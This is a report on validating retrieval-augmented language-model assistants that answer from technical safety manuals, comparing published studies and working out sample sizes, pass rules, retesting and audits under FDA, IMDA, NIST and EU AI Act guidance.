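In *RAG in the Aerospace Domain*, Petniunas, Iturra-Bocaz and Galuscakova (2026) built a system that searches more than 10,000 NASA technical documents and reports of lessons from past missions. They evaluated it with automated metrics and user studies, and concluded that it is effective for both technical and non-technical users. User studies can reveal problems that comparison with a reference cannot, such as answers that readers misunderstand. But they are much weaker evidence that an answer is complete, because a user who doesn't know about the lockout could be satisfied with answer A.

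Medical-device makers have to keep their safety analyses up to date as designs and software change. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 papers on using language models for safety engineering. Few of them dealt with medical devices, and many relied on public examples, which a model may have seen in training. The paper proposes a test that would compare prompting alone, retrieval, and a full system with expert review. The test would use at least two unpublished or newly built cases, with expert analyses as the reference, and would record any disagreement between the experts.

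The plan is stronger than most of the completed studies, but it has no results yet, and none of its nine measures accounts for severity.

### The results side by side

The table covers the studies that scored answers, except the NASA study, which is mainly about usefulness to readers. Ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

| Study | Questions | Reference from | Graded by | Main result with retrieval | Closest figure to a critical-error rate |
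|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masanneck and colleagues, guidelines supplied | 130, four runs | Neurologists | Blinded neurologists | 87% correct (80–91%) | "Wrong": 3.7% (1.5–8.4%) |
| Masanneck and colleagues, restricted web search | 130, four runs | Same as above | Blinded neurologists | Best version: 89% correct (83–93%) | "Wrong": hardly changed by restriction in stronger versions |
| Vollmer and colleagues | 50 | Reviewers, from the guideline | LLM judge; surgeons whose blinding failed | Accuracy up 0.64 points (0.47–0.80) | Hallucinations: 4% (1–13% for one model) |
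| Samsami and Sayed | 70 | Research team | LLM judge, checked by a blinded engineer | Score up 1.3 to 1.5 points | Unacceptable: 7% (3–16%) to 19% (11–29%) |
| Ndum and colleagues | 12 | Experts | Experts, no blinding reported | Correctness 0.875 | None |
| Hwang and Lee | 220 | Gemini 3.0 Pro | Software | Citation score 0.46 to 0.62 | None |
| Balu and colleagues | 58 | Safety experts | GPT-3.5 | No clear gain in similarity | None |
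| Kim and Kim | About 2,000 | Tribunal | LLM judge and software | Judge's score up 0.38 points | None |
| Wagner and colleagues | 10 | Customer-support replies | Mistral 7B | Median correctness 10/10 | None |

In the most carefully graded studies, retrieval from the right document helped, especially when the model was weak or unlikely to know the content. In the medical study with 18 experts, however, retrieval made answers slightly less factual. Search quality probably explains much of the difference. The passages retrieved in that study covered only a third of the required statements, while the oral-cancer study searched only the one guideline that contained the answers. A plant's results will likely depend on how reliably its own search finds the right manual and revision.

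Retrieval made little difference in the automotive study and on two of the three maritime measures, but the scoring in those cases was too coarse to show much. A model could also answer the automotive question about rain from general knowledge. Neither result is good evidence that retrieval is useless for safety analysis.

Citation results differ even more, partly because each study counts something different, so the figures can't be ranked against each other. In the first neurology study, GPT-4o with the guidelines fabricated at least part of a source in 14 percent of its answers. The Korean study gave full credit only for citing one particular sub-clause, so an answer that cited another clause with the same content could lose points.

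None of the studies defined critical errors in advance and counted them separately. The neurologists' "wrong" category is the best substitute, and it suggests that even a system with the right guidelines could fail seriously on 2 to 8 percent of such questions. That estimate comes from a 2024 model, and a current one might well do better.

The engineering tests provide even less evidence about omissions. In the construction study, 66 of the 70 questions are about something stated directly in the document, such as a cable's diameter, and the Korean questions each come from a single sub-clause. A system could answer all of them correctly and still omit the lockout from a ten-step procedure, because none requires combining instructions from two distant chapters.

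## How should a validation be planned, and when must it be repeated?

Most published tests on technical documents started from a set of questions and reported the system's score. A plant has a more specific decision to make, such as whether technicians may work from the valve assistant's answers, so its plan should start from that decision and then choose questions that help make it.

### The use and the worst error

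The plan begins with who will use the answers, what they will use them for, and what other safeguards could keep a wrong answer from causing an injury. The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft from the US drug regulator, usefully defines a model's risk by how much the model influences a decision and how bad a wrong decision would be.

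In one of its examples, a model alone determines which trial participants can go home after taking a drug with a life-threatening side effect, so the risk is high. In another, a model checks the fill level of every vial of a drug, but the manufacturer also measures a sample from each batch. A wrong fill level would still be serious, but the second check reduces the model's influence, so the risk is medium.

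Suppose technicians will use the valve assistant for about 50 jobs a month on pressurised valves. The worst plausible error is an answer that leaves out the lockout. A shift supervisor already checks the isolation before each job, so the plant decides to tolerate critical errors in at most 2 percent of answers, or about one a month. If the supervisor misses one in ten of these errors, about one a year will get through. Without the supervisor, about twelve a year would get through, and a 2 percent limit would be far too high. Some plants would find even one a year unacceptable and need a stricter limit.

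### How many questions, from how many manuals?

A validation needs 149 independent answers with no critical errors to show with 95 percent confidence that the critical error rate is below 2 percent, according to the zero-error formula. The number rises to 165 if the graders catch only 90 percent of critical errors.

A good system can easily fail this test. A system with a true critical-error rate of 0.5 percent, a quarter of the maximum allowed, would answer all 149 questions without a critical error only 47 percent of the time. A plan that allows one critical error needs 236 questions, but the same system would pass it 67 percent of the time.

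Questions that the team draws at random from a log of real ones count as independent, even if several concern the same manual. If experts instead write several questions per manual, the design effect applies. With a correlation of 0.2 between questions on the same manual, the plan needs:

| Questions per manual | Questions in total | Manuals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 149 | 149 |
| 2 | 179 | 90 |
| 5 | 269 | 54 |
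| 10 | 418 | 42 |

With fewer than 30 manuals, no number of questions would be enough. A plant that owns only 25 should therefore collect real questions during a supervised pilot and sample from those. The result will apply only to those 25 manuals, not to any the plant buys later.

A validation mainly requires expert time. TREC's assessors needed two and a half hours per question to write nuggets by hand. At that rate, one expert would need about 370 hours for 149 references.

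### Rules to settle before the test

Before anyone runs the system, the team writes down the plan and gives a dated copy to someone outside the project:

| Item | Plan for the valve assistant |
|---|---|
| Use | Step lists for about 50 jobs a month on pressurised valves |
| Tolerable rate | Critical errors in at most 2% of answers |
| Questions | 149, drawn at random from the pilot's log |
| Critical error | A claim rated severe that is missing or wrong; if the experts disagree on the rating, it counts as severe |
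| Pass rule | No critical errors, with one run per question |
| Analysis | One-sided 95% upper limit; ordinary errors reported separately |
| After a failure | Fix the cause and test once more, on new questions |

The last row matters because every retest is another chance to pass by luck. A system with a true rate of exactly 2 percent has about a 5 percent chance of passing one test, but about a 14 percent chance of passing at least one of three.

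The team also has to keep the test material separate from the material used to tune the system. In its draft, the FDA asks for test data from a different clinical trial or different production batches, for example, and for a justification of any overlap. A RAG system must be able to search the manuals it will answer from, so the plant can't withhold them. But developers who adjust the chunk size until the system handles one manual's tables correctly will probably get inflated scores on other questions about that manual. They could tune on manuals for retired equipment instead.

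### If the experts can supply only 40 questions

If 40 answers contain no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is still 7.2 percent, well above the plan's 2 percent. When the evidence falls short, the options listed in the FDA draft include testing more rigorously, adding other evidence or controls, changing the model, and rejecting or revising the proposed use.

The plant could revise the use to support a much narrower claim by restricting the assistant to 50 common jobs and storing one answer for each. Suppose experts check 40 of these answers at random and find no critical errors. If two of the 50 were faulty, the chance that both were among the ten unchecked answers would be less than 4 percent. The team can therefore claim with 95 percent confidence that at most one stored answer, or 2 percent, is faulty. The limit is lower because the experts have read most of the answers that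 technicians will see. However, if the faulty answer is for a very common job, it will affect more than 2 percent of the work. The assistant also can't answer new questions, which removes much of the reason for using a language model.

The other option is for an engineer to check every answer against the current manual before the technician sees it. The error rate in the answers the technician sees is then the system's error rate multiplied by the share of errors the engineer misses. To bring 7.2 percent down to 2 percent, the engineer has to catch at least 72.3 percent of critical errors.

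The FDA draft says that when a person is part of the process, the evaluation should cover the person and the model together. The team can plant 20 critical errors, such as missing lockouts, among correct answers and count how many an engineer finds. Finding 18 narrowly fails to show a sufficient catch rate, because the lower 95 percent limit is 71.7 percent. Finding 19 is enough, since the lower limit rises to 78 percent. Passing this test is a weaker guarantee than 149 clean answers, because it relies on two uncertain limits and on the engineer staying as careful in the sixth month as in the test.

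The reviews can also supply the missing evidence. At 50 jobs a month, the engineer will have checked 149 answers in about three months, and the review could then end if none contained a critical error. The plan has to specify that only the first 149 answers count. If the count restarted after every critical error, even a bad system would eventually produce 149 answers in a row without one.

### What official guidance asks for

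The most practical official document is IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines from Singapore's media and technology regulator. It recommends setting pass marks before testing, including "hard-gates" for outputs linked to severe or irreversible harm, where even rare failures are unacceptable. It also warns that an application that is 99 percent accurate can still fail dangerously in the remaining 1 percent of cases.

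Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, has 1,600 prompts and a default pass mark of 95 percent safe responses. That mark would allow up to 80 failures on the full set, but even one failure involving harmful specialised advice requires investigation, whatever the overall score.

IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, with more edge cases where the risk is higher. It doesn't connect these numbers to the hard-gates. A system that passes a zero-failure gate on 30 prompts could still fail up to 9.5 percent of the time, and with 200 prompts, that limit falls to 1.5 percent. A footnote says that detecting a failure rate of 0.01 percent with 99.99 percent confidence takes roughly 10,000 prompts, but the correct figure is about 92,000. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing at least one failure at that rate is 63 percent.

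Two other parts of the kit need care in a safety test. IMDA allows teams to relax a pass mark after seeing the results if the failures are minor or other safeguards cover them, as long as they document the evidence. A team that does this should confirm the new mark on fresh questions. According to the kit, a team testing a question-answering application may also put correctness ahead of completeness, because users can ask follow-up questions. For the valve, that would excuse answer A for leaving out the lockout.

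Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) separate two meanings of accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for the US standards institute NIST. Benchmark accuracy is a system's performance on the exact questions in the test, while generalized accuracy is its performance on the wider set of questions that the test represents. Benchmark accuracy is enough for validating the 50 stored answers, but validating an assistant that takes new questions requires generalized accuracy, which has wider confidence intervals.

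The report recommends statistical models that estimate the systems' abilities and the questions' difficulties together, and demonstrates them on 22 language models. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of this work, gives an example of what they can show. A set of language models averaged about 83 percent on two tasks, reading small tables and judging logical arguments. Results differed more from question to question on the table task, and more between repeated runs of the same question on the logic task. A tester would therefore gain more from extra questions on the first task and extra runs on the second. If a single system makes no critical errors, however, these statistical models have no variation to estimate from, and the zero-error limit is more useful. The summary discusses average accuracy and doesn't give a minimum number of questions or treat critical errors separately.

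NIST has also been drafting broader guidance. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes preliminary testing practices and was open for comment until the end of March 2026. In August, NIST (2026) announced TEVV-Athlon, a draft framework that organisations can adapt to assess their own applications.

In its guidance, the FDA asks for a confidence interval with every performance estimate but gives no sample size. It considers severity when rating the overall decision but doesn't ask for a separate count of critical errors. The guidance covers AI that produces evidence about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs, so a maintenance assistant would normally fall outside it. The FDA still listed the guidance as a draft in mid-2026.

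Commenters had asked the FDA to address generative AI (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders seek clarity in FDA’s AI in regulatory decision-making draft guidance*), and the agency published a separate discussion paper on it in August 2026 (Reuter, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations*). The timing of any further rules is hard to predict because the commissioner and the chief AI officer have both left (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*).

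The EU AI Act is binding law, but its accuracy duties are general. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their life cycle. Providers must state the accuracy levels and the metrics in the instructions for use. Article 9 requires them to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance. Neither article sets a sample size or requires a separate count of critical errors. The valve assistant may not count as high-risk, depending on what equipment it serves and whether it acts as a safety component.

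### Which changes void the result?

A test result applies to one system, one set of documents and one kind of use. A change to any of these can make at least part of the result out of date:

| Change | Effect | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, prompt or search settings | Any answer may change | The whole test |
| Revision of one manual | Answers about that equipment may be out of date, and so may the references | Update the references, then retest questions about that manual |
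| New manual in the index | The search may return it for old questions | Test the new manual, and check what the search now returns for the old questions |
| New users or kinds of question | The test no longer resembles actual use | Test questions from the new group |
| Judge model or grading instructions | Scores may change even if the answers don't | Recalibrate the judge against experts |

Validation can easily miss errors after a manual is revised. For example, if revision 6 raises the bolt torque from 85 to 95 N·m and nobody updates the reference answer, an assistant that still retrieves revision 5 will keep passing with the old value.

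Even a small change to the prompt can have wide effects. IMDA warns that changing the prompt to fix one kind of failure can cause others, and recommends repeating the same tests after any significant change to the application.

A judge's error rates can also change when the judge hasn't. In *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, which describes how Meta evaluates customer-service agents, Luo and Gao (2026) say a team should measure the judge again after changes to the product, its traffic, the guidelines, the reference process, the judge's prompt or the underlying model. Their reason is that a judge shrinks real differences. If Youden's J is 0.8, a true rise of 5 points in the agent's error rate appears as a rise of 4. If J changes at the same time, the team can't tell how much of the measured change is real.

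Some changes are predictable enough to plan for. *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (Yoo, 2025) reports that in August 2025 the FDA issued final guidance on "predetermined change control plans" for medical devices that use AI. Before modifying a device, the manufacturer describes the planned changes and how it will test them. A plant could do the same for its yearly manual updates.

### Regression tests and audits in use

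Repeating the whole test doesn't always require new references. If the system passed and the developers never saw the questions, the team can reuse the same questions and references for the next model version. But the reused set will still lack any kind of question that the first sample missed.

For routine changes, the plant can keep a separate regression set, a fixed group of questions that it runs after every update. This set should include every question that has produced a critical error and several about isolation. A set of 40 questions has an 87 percent chance of revealing an update that breaks 5 percent of answers, but only a 33 percent chance if the update breaks 1 percent. Developers will also come to know these questions well, so a pass doesn't renew the 2 percent limit.

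Audits of real answers can renew the validation. Suppose an expert checks 25 randomly chosen answers a month, listing the critical claims from the manual before reading each answer. After six months without a critical error, the plant has 150 checked answers and an upper confidence limit of 2 percent on the critical error rate. This works only if the system stays the same. If the plant changes the model every three months, it never gets more than 75 answers from one version, and the limit never falls below 3.9 percent. Frequent updates therefore reduce the evidence available for each version, even when each new model is better.

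These audits can also miss a sudden deterioration for a while. If the critical-error rate jumped to 5 percent, the first month's audit would have a 72 percent chance of finding at least one critical error, and the first two months' audits together would have a 92 percent chance. User complaints can't replace the audits, because users may not notice an omission, and Luo and Gao cite evidence that user feedback can be sparse and come mostly from a small group.

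Luo and Gao use repeated human audits both to check the judge and to update the reference labels. When the auditor and the judge disagree, the team may correct the label, rewrite the guideline or improve the judge. Measurement quality improved over successive audits, but the studies were observational, so the improvement may have had other causes. The human reference labels needed revision along the way, and a plant should expect to revise its own.

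The plan should also say what happens when an audit finds a critical error. The plant can immediately send that kind of question back to an engineer for review, find out whether the search, the documents or the model caused the error, and add the question to the regression set. It can do this even though one error in 25 answers doesn't prove that the critical error rate is above 2 percent. A system at exactly 2 percent would produce at least one in about 40 percent of months.
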